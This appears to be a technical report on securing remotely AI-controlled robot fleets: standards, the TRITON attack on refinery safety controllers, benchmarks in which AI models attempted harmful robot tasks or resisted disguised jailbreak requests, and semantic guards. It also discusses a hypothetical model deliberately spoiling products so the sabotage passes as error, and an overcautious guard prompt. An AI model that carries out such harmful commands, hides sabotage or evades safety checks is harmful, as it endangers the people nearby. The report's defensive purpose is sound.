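Cybersecurity doesn't appear in the 2011 edition of ISO 10218. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Part 1 of the 2025 edition requires the robot's maker to assess cyber threats. If the assessment shows that a threat could create a risk, the maker has to secure the communication interfaces, authenticate users and use encrypted protocols. Part 2 requires the integrator to assess threats to the finished installation and prevent unauthorised access to its controls.

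These measures depend on which threats the assessment covers. If a maker or integrator treats the remote model as a trusted component, the assessment may cover criminals on the network but not the model itself.

The new edition also sets conditions for activating remote control and gives local control priority. IDEC lists a single point of control among the new topics, so two stations can't control the robot at once. These rules help a technician working beside the robot, but they help less when an arm follows a remote model in automatic mode, often with nobody beside it. Giving local movement commands priority also doesn't by itself protect the stored limits.

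Other clauses require safety-related messages to be protected against corruption, delay and masking, in which a message falsely appears to be a genuine safety message. They also require the integrator to tell the user which security functions exist, such as firewalls and recovery plans, and what the user must do to keep them effective, including installing updates.

Makers have begun to have their products checked. In February 2026, the testing company SGS confirmed that the CR 30H arms from the Chinese maker Dobot met all the cybersecurity requirements of ISO 10218-1:2025. The assessment covered:

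- threat modelling and risk assessment
- access control and user authentication
- secure communication
- protection of the configuration
- management of ports and interfaces
- secure software updates

The list includes the configuration and the update channel. SGS announced the result in a press release without test details, so an operator would still have to ask whether someone could change a safety limit remotely. The assessment also concerned Part 1, which applies to the robot itself. An integrator who connects the arm to a model's server creates a new route to the arm, and that route needs its own assessment under Part 2.

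Techman Robot (2026), a Taiwanese robot maker, announced in October that the testing body DEKRA had certified its S Series arms to Security Level 2 of IEC 62443-4-2, a security standard for industrial components. Level 2 of the four levels covers intruders with simple methods, few resources and general skills, so the certification is weak evidence that an arm would resist a well-funded group or a highly capable AI model.

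### What EU law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data, including the safety configuration, against accidental and intentional corruption. Connecting a remote device to a machine must not lead to a hazardous situation, and the machine has to collect evidence of interventions in its software or configuration. On a robot like MiR's, such a record could have exposed a change that didn't show during normal driving, if the intruder couldn't erase the record.

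The regulation also requires the maker to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change the settings in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning.

A machine with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that operates with some autonomy must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. These requirements would clearly cover a robot that keeps learning from its own experience. It is less clear whether they cover a robot whose remote model stays fixed until a company replaces it with a newly trained version, because the robot doesn't change its own behaviour.

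A draft European standard is meant to help manufacturers meet the regulation's duties to protect machines against corruption. EVS's *prEN 50742:2025* (2025) covers software, data and hardware that could affect a machine's safety, including interfaces to remote devices. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* describes the draft as the framework for the regulation's security requirements.

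The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to EU-OSHA (2025), the EU's agency for safety at work, and Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm. A summary from the European Parliament gives 14 January. Machines that reach the EU market before the regulation applies must comply with the 2006 Machinery Directive, so many robots will still be working under the old rules years later.

The EU's AI Act would have added duties for AI in safety components, but a 2026 amendment removed machinery from the direct scope of its high-risk rules. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* reports that the European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation, and argues that the regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific duties in the meantime. This is largely right for data governance and quality management, although its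 clauses on self-evolving behaviour cover part of the gap.

### Correcting a whole fleet quickly

The protections that best keep intruders out also slow down urgent corrections. Suppose an operator discovers that the speed limit on all 1,000 example robots is too high. The table lists the options from strongest to weakest protection, assuming that a technician with a key takes 15 minutes per robot and a staff member who checks the values and presses a button takes 3 minutes.

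| Design | What an intruder would need | Work to correct 1,000 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Physical switch that blocks writing | The key and access to each robot | 250 hours |
| Signed file and a button at the robot | The signing key and a person at each robot | 50 hours |
| Signed file only | The signing key | Minutes |
| Different password for each robot | The list of passwords | Minutes |
| One password for all robots | One password | Minutes |

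Ten technicians would need 25 working hours to correct every robot with a physical switch. If each robot stood still until its turn, the average wait would be 12.5 hours, and the fleet would lose about 12,500 robot-hours, or 0.3% of its yearly operation. If the robots were spread over 200 sites and each site added four hours of travel, the same team would need about 13 working days, and the loss would rise to 1.3%.

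ABB and FANUC require a physical test after a change to the safety settings, so somebody has to visit each robot even if the new limit arrives over the network. The switch must be locked to protect a robot. In the TRITON attack on a petrochemical plant's safety system, someone had left that system's switch unlocked.

A compromise is to let the server tighten limits but never loosen them. The operator could then reduce the speed limit on 1,000 robots from 1.0 to 0.5 m/s within minutes, and technicians could restore the higher limit later with a key. An intruder who took over the server couldn't make the robots faster but could slow or stop the fleet, which can be costly and sometimes dangerous.

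Allowing only remote changes that make a limit stricter works for settings with a clear safe direction, such as speed. It doesn't work for tool dimensions or payload, where a value that is too high or too low can cause harm. Moving a virtual wall may protect one person while exposing another. The robot should apply a lower speed limit only once it has slowed down, because otherwise the change could trigger an emergency stop on every moving arm.

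Legal checks may delay other corrections. ABB explains that a "substantial modification" under the Machinery Regulation makes a machine count as new, so it needs a new conformity assessment. SGS's *Get ready for EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2025) warns that even software updates may require reassessment. Substantial modifications are changes that create a hazard or increase a risk, so lowering a speed limit would probably not count, but installing new software for the safety controller might.

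Strict locks can also delay fixes for known flaws. Trend Micro found that operators may put off updates because they fear downtime or new faults. From December 2027, makers of connected products sold in the EU will have to provide free security updates, generally for at least five years, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Finds Its Next Frontier in 5 Million Factory Robots*. A robot used for ten years could therefore go without security updates for the last five.

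Updating ordinary software and the safety configuration through separate channels would ease this conflict. The operator could then fix a flaw like the one in PolyScope over the network within a day, while the safety limits stayed locked. After each update, the safety controller should display its checksum on its own screen so that staff can compare it with the recorded value. If the two differ, the robot should stay out of service until a technician has found out why.

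## What did the TRITON attack show about safety systems?

In 2017, intruders installed malware called TRITON on the safety controllers of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. The attack targeted the same kind of equipment as a robot's safety controller, though no robots were involved. According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia et al., 2022), TRITON was the first publicly reported malware aimed at a plant's safety system.

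### A refinery's safety layer

A refinery's ordinary control system keeps temperatures and pressures at their working values. A separate control system, called the safety instrumented system, shuts the plant down when the process leaves its safe limits. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report on TRITON (also called TRISIS) by the industrial security company Dragos, gives examples of shutdown actions, including stopping rotating machinery and cutting off the inflow of gas.

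Suppose the control system holds a vessel at 10 bar, and the safety system closes the inlet valve at 15 bar. If someone raised that limit to 30 bar, the vessel would still work normally, but the safety system would no longer close the valve if the pressure rose to 20 bar. The investigator who led the first response at Petro Rabigh told E&E News, an energy news service, that the worst case there was a release of toxic hydrogen sulfide or an explosion.

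Petro Rabigh used Triconex controllers from Schneider Electric. Each has three processors that run the same program and vote on every output. If each processor were independently wrong once in 1,000 decisions, at least two would be wrong on the same decision about three times in a million. Voting doesn't help if an intruder loads the same wrong program into all three.

### From the office network to the controllers

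Accounts of the attack differ in places. The dates here follow Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which draws on public reports.

The intruders had entered the company's office network by May 2017 through a badly configured firewall. They may have arrived much earlier, since Jeffries and colleagues cite a finding by the security company Mandiant that the intruders spent at least a year there before reaching the safety system. They used stolen administrator passwords to move into the plant network. Around 29 May they reached the engineering workstation, the computer engineers use to program the safety controllers.

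A physical key switch on each controller should have stopped the intruders from reprogramming it. The controller accepts no program changes while the key is set to "run". Engineers turn the key to "program" to make changes and should turn it back afterwards. According to E&E News, the intruders could overwrite only controllers that staff had left in program mode, and they compromised at least six. The switches were probably already set to "program", because nobody can turn a physical key over a network and the investigators came to doubt that an insider had helped. Idaho National Laboratory, however, writes that the intruders set the key themselves.

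On 2 June, an early version of the malware accidentally tripped one controller and halted the refinery. Schneider Electric's specialists ran tests on site and took the controller back to their laboratory, but found nothing very unusual. The engineers blamed a mechanical fault and restarted the refinery after a week. The intruders kept their access for another two months and tested their software several times.

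On 4 August they installed a new version, disguised as the maker's program for reading the controllers' logs. It was designed to hide extra code in a controller's working memory so that the intruders could later read and change the safety program. It could also disable a check that compares the running code with a stored copy. Operators saw alarms from the controllers during the installation but dismissed them because the plant's procedures required such alarms to be acknowledged only once a day.

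The attack failed because of mistakes in the malware. The code in the redundant processors no longer passed a validation check, and six controllers shut the refinery down. The refinery stayed closed until 14 August and lost about $938,000 in revenue. Sources told E&E News that the intruders had not meant to trigger a shutdown and wanted to keep their access for later use.

The shutdown prompted a wider investigation, which found the malware, but the intruders were hard to remove. When the company introduced login codes sent by text message, the intruders changed phone numbers in its records to capture the codes. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) reports that they later regained access to a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

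### The dispute over a product flaw

Dragos wrote in December 2017 that the malware used "no inherent vulnerability" in Schneider Electric's products. Schneider Electric at first believed this too, according to SecurityWeek's *Triton Malware Exploited Zero-Day in Schneider Electric Devices*. But in January 2018 the company announced that the malware had used a previously unknown flaw in the controller's built-in software. CyberScoop's *Schneider Electric* explains that the flaw let an intruder gain higher privileges on the controller. It affected versions 10.0 to 10.4 of the software on one processor model, according to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)* (2018). The corrected version dates from June 2018, according to the FBI.

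Dragos probably couldn't have found the flaw, because it had not received two of the malware's files. Idaho National Laboratory's account indicates that one of those files contained the code that exploited the flaw.

The malware first had to load a program into the controller, which required the key to be in program mode. AusCERT (2018), an Australian security response team, confirms this in its copy of the official advisory. The program then used the flaw to take full control. Once the hidden code was in place, it responded to the intruders whatever the key's position, so turning the key back would not have locked them out.

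Schneider Electric argued that the attack would have failed if the refinery had followed the company's advice on the key, which is well supported. It also argued that the controllers worked as designed by shutting the plant down. That overstates how well the design worked, because malware without the mistakes might not have triggered a shutdown. Dragos notes that safety controllers of this generation typically had two built-in emergency accounts that users could not control, and that newer Triconex models no longer have them.

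### Who carried out the attack

In October 2018 the security company FireEye, Mandiant's parent, linked the attack to a state research institute in Moscow, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics. FireEye expressed high confidence in the link but had no specific evidence that the institute had built the TRITON malware. The US Treasury sanctioned the institute two years later, as RFE/RL's *U.S. Sanctions Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware That Targets Industrial Systems* (2020) reports.

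In March 2022, US prosecutors unsealed a June 2021 indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at the institute. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, he and others designed the malware to make the safety system operate unsafely while appearing normal. In 2018, they allegedly researched similar US refineries and tried unsuccessfully to break into the owner's computers. The Treasury then sanctioned Gladkikh and two of the institute's leaders, according to CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions Russian research center blamed for Trisis malware*.

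The indictment's claims are allegations, and the department stresses that the accused are presumed innocent. The indictment doesn't name the refinery, but Hart Energy notes that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia and that earlier reports identified it as Petro Rabigh.

### What carries over to robots

Petro Rabigh's network design appeared to separate the office from the plant, but the actual configuration let the intruders through. According to Dragos, such gaps are common because plants connect their safety controllers to the wider network to save on wiring and collect data, and operators may not know about every connection. A robot's safety controller can likewise appear as a separate box on a diagram and still be reachable over the robot's internal network, as MiR's safety PLC was. An operator can test the separation by trying to open the safety controller's configuration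 service from the computer that receives the remote model's commands; the attempt should fail.

The FBI recommends a gateway that passes data in only one direction. With such a gateway on a robot, the safety controller could report speeds and stops to the server, but nothing on the server's side could send it a new limit.

Staff can also forget to lock a physical switch. If technicians serviced each robot in the example fleet once a year and forgot to lock its switch after 1% of visits, about 10 of the 1,000 robots would be unlocked at any time. The FBI recommends regular checks of the keys and an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode, but Petro Rabigh's operators had grown used to dismissing alarms. A robot could instead be designed not to start work until someone locks the switch, which would be much less disruptive for one robot than for a refinery.

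A disabled safety system also gives no sign of trouble until the plant needs it. Suppose a plant needs its safety system once every ten years and tests it once a year. A random fault would stay hidden for six months on average, so the chance that the plant needs the system during that time is about 5%. An attacker who controls both the process and the safety system can disable the safety system and deliberately cause an emergency that requires it. The investigators at Petro Rabigh concluded that the intruders had breached the control system as well. On a robot, an intruder could raise the speed limit and command a fast movement a second later.

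The shutdown in June was a chance to catch the intruders two months earlier. Idaho National Laboratory lists 41 signs of the attack that appeared before the August shutdown and rates 14 of them as easy to notice. But the engineers were looking for a broken part. TRITON's hidden code existed only in working memory and would have disappeared when the controller restarted, which may have made evidence of the attack harder to find.

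Restarting is also the usual first response when a robot stops for no obvious reason. If a safety controller reports a mismatch between its processors, staff should save its memory and logs before restarting it. They should also compare its software and settings with the approved versions, even if the robot works normally afterwards.

### Refineries and robot fleets compared

The FBI reports that TRITON's makers built it for one controller model and a small range of software versions. Dragos points out that even two plants with the same controllers have different safety programs, so an attacker would need to study each process separately. Because this takes a lot of effort, especially if the aim is physical damage, Dragos considered the attack hard to repeat elsewhere. Five years later, CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022) found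 no indication that the group had intentionally disrupted any US energy infrastructure.

At Petro Rabigh, the intruders had to test their software on the refinery's own network, and the first failed attempt stopped production. A fleet of identical robots lacks this protection, because an attacker could buy one robot, practise on it in private, and then use the finished attack on the rest.

| | Petro Rabigh | Example fleet of 1,000 robots |
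|---|---|---|
| Safety program | Specific to the plant | The same on every robot |
| Route to the safety controllers | Through several networks | Possibly one update service |
| Physical lock | A key switch, left in program mode | Depends on the robot; it may have none |
| Worst direct harm | A toxic release or explosion at one site | Separate injuries at many sites |
| Protection without software | Relief valves, barriers around hazardous material | Spring brakes, fences, weak motors on some arms |

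Moving robot arms have far less energy than a petrochemical plant can release. At 1.0 m/s, the example arm and its load have about 7.5 joules of kinetic energy, using the 15 kg effective mass from the contact formula. Together, the 1,000 arms have 7,500 joules, about as much as burning 0.2 grams of petrol releases. E&E News compares the danger at Petro Rabigh with the 2005 explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, which killed 15 people. No movement of a robot arm could cause an explosion of that size, but the robots' batteries hold more energy than their moving arms and could start fires.

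However, the number of people hurt depends on how close they are to the equipment as well as on its energy. A robot often works within reach of a person, and a blow to the chest at 1.0 m/s already exceeds the permitted force. Refineries can keep people away from the most dangerous equipment, which is harder in a warehouse where people and robots share the aisles.

A large fleet gives an attacker more chances to make a visible mistake. Suppose faulty malware has a 0.5% chance of tripping each controller it infects. The chance of at least one shutdown is 3% with six controllers and over 99% with 1,000 robots, of which about five would stop. But if each robot stops once a week for a harmless reason, the fleet already has about 143 stops a day, and five more would be hard to notice. Operators would discover the attack only if someone examined the cause of each stop.

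The robot cases described earlier were less serious than TRITON. They were either demonstrations by researchers or flaws with no reported attack, and none was a confirmed attack on the safety layers of a working fleet. Such an attack could still have gone unnoticed, because an intruder who raised a robot's speed limit without making a mistake would cause no shutdown for anyone to investigate.

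## Which harmful actions stay within every limit?

Many harmful actions break no limit. A robot that pours bleach into a cup moves at the same speed, with the same force and in the same zone as one that pours water. An attacker who controls a robot's remote model can therefore sometimes cause harm without breaking into its safety layer. TRITON's makers, by contrast, had to break into a refinery's safety system before they could use the refinery's process to cause damage.

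*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a report on an earlier Google model, uses the term "semantic safety" for the many common-sense constraints that apply around people. It treats collision avoidance as a separate, lower-level task.

### Seven harms from ordinary movements

The table gives one case of each kind for the example robot. In all seven, the arm stays below 0.5 m/s and touches nobody.

| Harm | Example | Why no limit stops it |
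|---|---|---|
| Hazardous object, handled slowly | The robot sets a can of compressed air on a lit burner | The controller measures the arm's movement, not the can's contents |
| Wrong substance | It brings a cleaner bleach instead of water to dilute an ammonia product | Both bottles weigh about the same |
| Water on electronics | It empties a jug over a server | The arm stays inside its zone |
| Heater left on | It switches on a 2 kW heater and drives away | Pressing the switch takes little force |
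| Blocked door | It parks in front of a fire exit | Standstill counts as the safe state |
| Spoiled product | It leaves chilled medicine on a warm shelf for three hours, then puts it back | Each movement is a normal delivery |
| Person filmed | It stands outside a changing room with its camera on | Nothing moves |

Speed and force limits restrict the energy the robot itself delivers. In these cases, the damage comes from another source, such as a chemical reaction, mains electricity or a recording. The heater gives off 2,000 joules every second, about 270 times the kinetic energy of the example arm at 1.0 m/s. Filming may also go unnoticed in network traffic, because a vision-language-action model (VLA) on a server already needs a steady supply of images.

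If a model spoils products on purpose, the damage can pass for ordinary error. In a pilot at two Mercedes-Benz plants, a humanoid running Google's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted metal brackets into trays with 96% success, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026). If each tray counts as one attempt, 1,000 trays would include about 40 errors, give or take 6 by chance. People would probably not notice if the model deliberately spoiled five more.

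A robot can also harm someone by taking an object away. Lindahl (2025) describes research from Carnegie Mellon University in which AI models overwhelmingly approved a command to remove a wheelchair, crutch or cane from its user.

### What the robot standard leaves out

ISO 10218-2:2025 does not cover hazards from inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metals, acids and bases (ISO, 2025). It also leaves out hazards from processing any material, including food and pharmaceuticals, and from work in potentially explosive surroundings. Hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access are excluded too. Like Part 1, the standard excludes consumer and service robots, and it does not cover robots that provide healthcare. Laboratory automation does not count as medical, so the standard can cover a laboratory arm but not the hazards of the acid it carries.

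Because of these exclusions, acid moved by a robot needs its own risk assessment under other rules, and the robot cell's compliance with the standard is no evidence that anyone has done one. The exclusions don't ban using a robot to move acid.

The list of exclusions does not mention servers getting wet or heaters being left on. The standard covers significant hazards in intended use and in misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee. A published experiment makes it much harder for an integrator to argue that nobody could foresee a remote model directing a robot to heat a compressed-air can.

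### What happens when someone simply asks

In September 2026, the benchmarking company Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test of three AI models on a pair of real robot arms. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* lists the five tasks: stabbing a baby doll, putting a compressed-air can on a burner, pushing a screwdriver into a toaster, placing a power bank in a pot of water, and pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. RoboPAIR had to rewrite harmful requests until a model complied, whereas Robocurve gave the instructions directly.

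Each model received each instruction 20 times, for 300 trials in total. Every scene also contained a harmless object, such as bread or a kettle, according to ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechla, robot „útočil“ na panenku*. In the scene with the doll, the instruction was to stab whatever wasn't bread. Human reviewers classified each trial.

| Model | Refusals on safety grounds | Attempts | Completed |
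|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 20 | 80 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2 | 97 | 60 |
| MolmoAct2 (Ai2) | 0 | 71 | 6 |

Fable refused 20 trials of the doll task. Tom's Hardware reports that it attempted all 80 of its other trials, but ČT24 mentions one refusal among them. No other task had a violent verb or a human-like target, so it's unclear from the test which one caused the refusals. MolmoAct2 never refused, but it turns images and instructions straight into movement and has no way to refuse in words, so its lack of refusals isn't evidence about its judgement.

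Many attempts failed because the models handled the objects badly. With the toaster, Fable succeeded in 6 of 20 trials and Astra in 7. ČT24 points out that the protection this clumsiness provides will disappear as robots become more skilful, and they are improving quickly. Google DeepMind reports success rates 30% to 100% higher for Gemini Robotics 2.5 than for earlier versions, depending on the task.

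RoboHarm is still a small test. It used one fixed wording per task and only five scenes, according to Digital Trends' *Worrying tests show AI robots following dangerous instructions like stabbing*. Repeating the same instruction twenty times shows how consistently a model responds to it, but little about how the model would respond to a different wording. The arms also overheated in 25 trials, although excluding those trials raises Astra's completion rate only from 61.9% to 64.5%.

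Speed limits would have made little difference because Astra's doll trials were slow, taking a median of 107 seconds. As with the screwdriver described earlier, a safety controller wouldn't detect that the gripper held a knife. The other four tasks involve no contact with a person.

### Benchmarks for judging harm

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's first ASIMOV benchmark, which included questions based on hospital injury reports. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo scored about 90% on these questions, compared with 49% for random answers. Gemini scored 83.6% across the whole benchmark.

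Later versions moved closer to real robot work. ASIMOV-2.0 added video and tested whether a model respects the limits of a particular robot body. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, summarises three weaknesses in the results. Models understood text better than video, none reasoned adequately about a specific robot's limits, and small on-device models scored below large cloud models. ASIMOV-Agentic followed in July 2026. Parada explains that it measures whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure.

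The newest version, ASIMOV-Jailbreak, dates from November 2026 and contains requests that disguise an unsafe action. Infobae reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of them, up from 82% for Gemini Robotics ER 2. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives 98.8% and 73.5%, respectively, on 1,500 prompts. All four rates come from Google, and nobody outside the company has verified them.

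Either pair shows a large improvement, but an attacker can keep trying. If each new disguise had a 0.5% chance of working, 100 independent attempts would have a 39% chance of at least one success. At 1.2% per attempt, that chance would be 70%. RoboHarm did not include a Gemini model, so it is unclear whether Argon's score would carry over to plain requests on a real arm.

### Guards that check the plan

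*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) presents RoboGuard, a separate guard that sits between the robot and any language-model planner. A designer writes the safety rules before the robot starts work. One module then interprets them for the current surroundings, and a second produces a plan that follows them. For the example robot, the rule "don't endanger people" might become "never enter the kitchen while holding the acid bottle". The second module can check exactly whether a plan meets that condition, but it can't check whether the first module chose the right condition.

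Other guards turn common-sense rules into geometric constraints. The filter in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) uses a language model to identify constraints that a 3D map doesn't show, and a control barrier function to enforce them. *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models* (Gu, Cheng and Gao, 2026) applies the idea to two robot arms, for instance to keep liquids out of the space above electronics.

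Geometric rules suit harms that depend on where one object is relative to another. A blocked exit should also be such a harm, but the 2024 paper leaves rules about "blocking" to future work. Geometric rules can't express that a heater has been on too long or that a bottle contains the wrong liquid.

A guard can also refuse too much. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (2025) describes adding Asimov's first law of robotics to the prompts of models that calculate how hard a robot should push. If an answer might break the law, the model had to set the force to zero and stop. The safeguard reduced harmful behaviour but also suppressed helpful tasks that need force. A robot with such a prompt might refuse to steady someone who is about to fall.

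### What a guard for meaning gives up

A speed check compares a measured number with a stored one. A guard that prevents the bleach accident has to recognise both bottles, know that their contents produce toxic gas together, and remember what is already in the cup. No engineer can list every dangerous combination in advance, so the guard needs a trained model, which lacks the simplicity that made the lower layers verifiable. Similarly, a barrier function does not decide whether an action is semantically acceptable or whether the site's rules permit it.

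Testing can't easily make up for this. Even if a guard passed all 1,500 prompts in ASIMOV-Jailbreak, that would show only, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than about 1 in 500 requests of that kind. Other kinds of requests would need their own tests.

Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's semantic, physical and operational safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier. The usual physical limits on movement offer almost no protection against the seven harms in the table, so preventing them depends almost entirely on the semantic and operational safeguards.

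### Would a small guard on the robot help?

Google's current arrangement is vulnerable to server failures. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs in the cloud, according to UA.News. If Argon runs there too, an intruder on the server could both bypass the supervisor and command the robot.

Defenders of semantic guards can reply that a guard can be useful without being perfect or verifiable. A small model on the robot, with its own training and camera, would not fail every time the remote model does. How much it helps depends on why the remote model failed.

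| Problem with the remote model | Effect of a separate guard on the robot |
|---|---|
| Faulty update | Helps, if the guard doesn't receive the same update |
| Intruder on the server | Helps, if the server can't replace the guard, though the intruder can practise on a robot of the same type |
| Sticker or disguised request | Helps only if the trick doesn't fool both models |
| Unfamiliar scene | Probably helps little, because a small model tends to know less |

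A guard trained separately from the remote model may still share its blind spots if both were built on the same general model. Developers often build robot models on general ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), for example, describes a model based on Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Suppose the guard misses 20% of harmful commands, independently of the remote model. If half of the harmful commands use a trick that also fools the guard, 60% get through. Even without such tricks, a bad model that makes ten different attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

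The guard works much better if it locks the robot after its first refusal until a person has checked the cause. The robot would then complete an average of only 0.25 harmful actions before it locked. However, work would also stop whenever the guard refused a harmless task. If the guard wrongly refuses 1% of harmless tasks and the robot does 100 tasks a day, the guard locks it needlessly about once a day.

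The guard also needs trustworthy information about the task. A camera can show that the robot is carrying bleach to station 4, but not whether station 4 ordered it. If the remote model supplies the order, the order could be false, so the guard has to get orders directly from the site's own system. The guard also needs a record of earlier steps, because each step may look harmless on its own. In Lindahl's article, the researcher Andrew Hundt stresses that many steps can separate an action from its consequences.

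The reply therefore holds for bad updates and most server intrusions, as long as the guard can only refuse commands and never relax a limit. It doesn't justify treating the guard as a safety function with a Performance Level.

### Limits that need no understanding

A site can also prevent some of these harms by controlling what the robot can reach, hold or switch on. The checks that Or says a command should pass include restricted zones, payload limits and task permissions. *ARC* also calls for rules on what a specific robot may do at a specific site, which a test of the model can't provide.

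| Restriction | Harm it prevents | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical cupboard that only staff can unlock | Wrong substance | A bottle that someone left out |
| Tool rack that releases knives only with a key | Stabbing or cutting | Other sharp objects |
| Gripper too weak to lift more than 1 kg | Large spills | Small bottles |
| Tool-orientation limit that keeps the gripper upright | Pouring over electronics | A dropped jug |
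| Timer built into the heater | Heater left on all night | Repeated switching |
| Forbidden floor area at the fire exit | Robot parked at the door | Crates that the robot pushes there |
| Lens cover that closes when the robot parks | Filming while idle | Filming during work |

None of these depends on a model's judgement, and engineers can specify several of them as ordinary safety functions. For the bleach and ammonia, two cupboards could share an interlock that lets only one door open at a time, but the robot could still take the bleach, close the door and then fetch the ammonia. If the ammonia cupboard also stays locked until a scale under the bleach shows the bottle's full weight, the robot can't take both bottles or pour out some bleach first. A bad model could still make the robot put another object of the same weight on the scale.

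If a robot's permissions depend on where it is, the safety layer needs a position reading that the remote model can't falsify. A magnetic strip in the floor, detected by a sensor wired to the safety controller, would provide one, but a map on the server would not. The forbidden area also has to be large enough that an emergency stop can't leave the robot in front of the exit.

Such restrictions are easier to apply to a robot with one narrow job than to a robot meant to do many. The humanoid that sorts brackets at Mercedes-Benz needs no knives, chemicals or heaters, so the plant can keep all of them out of its reach. But Google DeepMind also tested Gemini Robotics 2.5 on serving food with tongs and moving liquid with a pipette. A laboratory can't lock away the acid that its robot has to pipette, but it can limit the quantity. If the robot can reach only one 10 ml vial, it can't spill more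 than 10 ml, whatever the model commands.

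## What happens when a whole fleet misbehaves within its limits?

One person can deal with a robot parked in a doorway, but a remote model can send the same bad command to 1,000 robots within a minute. Each robot's safety layer checks only that robot's speed, force and position, so it can't detect the part of the harm that comes from the number of robots involved.

### Independent failures and shared ones

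Performance Level d (PL d) allows 0.4 to 4 dangerous failures a year across the example fleet. Each is a hardware fault in a single robot. With a check every 2,000 hours, a failed function stays hidden for 1,000 hours on average. At the highest failure rate PL d allows, about one robot in the fleet is therefore unprotected at any moment.

A mistake in a shared safety configuration, by contrast, affects every robot that uses it. If all 1,000 robots store the same speed limit, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this limit is dangerously high, the average number of unprotected robots is also one, but the actual number is either zero or 1,000.

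| | Separate hardware failures | Shared configuration error |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of unprotected robots | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that ten or more are unprotected at once | About 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Chance that all 1,000 are unprotected at once | Practically zero | 1 in 1,000 |

Better hardware improves only the first column, because a robot with two flawless channels would still enforce a wrong limit. A recent ISO technical report gives more exact formulas for the hourly rate, but they apply to control systems with one or two channels. They can account for two channels failing together inside one robot, but not for 1,000 robots failing together.

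Spare robots don't solve the problem either. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a design study in which robots maintain computers in space, gives a simple formula for the share of time that enough robots are working:

A_fleet ≈ (1 − q) × A

If robots fail independently and availability is 0.9995, adding a 0.001 probability of a fault that disables all of them lowers availability to 0.9985. That means about 13 hours a year without enough robots instead of about 4. Even an unlimited number of spares would leave nearly 9 hours. The study therefore calls for independent power, recovery software and passive mechanical parts as well as spare robots.

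### From 4,000 contacts a year to 12,000 in two hours

The force limits are based on the assumption that contact with people is occasional. If each robot accidentally touches someone once every 1,000 hours, the example fleet makes 4,000 contacts a year, or one an hour while all the robots are working. If a bad update makes each robot touch someone every ten minutes, and the operator needs two hours to withdraw it, each robot makes 12 contacts and the fleet makes 12,000, three years' worth at the normal rate.

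All of these contacts can be within the force limit, but a few may still injure someone. If one contact in 10,000 does, the fleet would normally injure someone about once every two and a half years, but with the bad update it would injure 1.2 people on average in two hours.

If each robot locked after an unexpected contact until someone on site released it, the total would fall from 12,000 contacts to 1,000, as long as nobody released a robot while the bad model was still running. Counting contacts across each site would reduce the total further. Suppose the fleet were spread over 50 sites with 20 robots each, and a local computer stopped all the robots on a site after two contacts within ten minutes. Under the bad update, the second contact at a site would come after about a minute, so the fleet would make roughly 100 contacts before every site had stopped. In normal operation, two contacts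 would occur within ten minutes of each other by chance about once every four years at each site, or 13 times a year across the fleet.

The count of contacts has to come from the robots' safety controllers, since a bad model could leave contacts out of its reports. If the robots can't tell crates from people, the count would also include bumps against crates, which could make false stops much more common.

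### Hazards that no single robot can measure

Each robot in the table is assumed to weigh 200 kg, carry 5 kg and be 0.8 m wide. In every row, each robot is within its own limits.

| Hazard | What one robot can detect | What several robots do together |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked exit | It has parked in a 2.4 m wide corridor and left 1.6 m free | Three robots side by side close the corridor |
| Crowding | A person is close, so it stands still | Four stationary robots surround the person, and none moves away |
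| Overloaded lift | It carries 5 kg | Five loaded robots weigh 1,025 kg in a lift built for 1,000 kg |
| Overloaded floor | It carries 5 kg | Twenty loaded robots weigh 4,100 kg on a platform built for 3,000 kg |
| Simultaneous charging | It draws 2 kW | Twenty robots draw 40 kW from a supply built for 16 kW |

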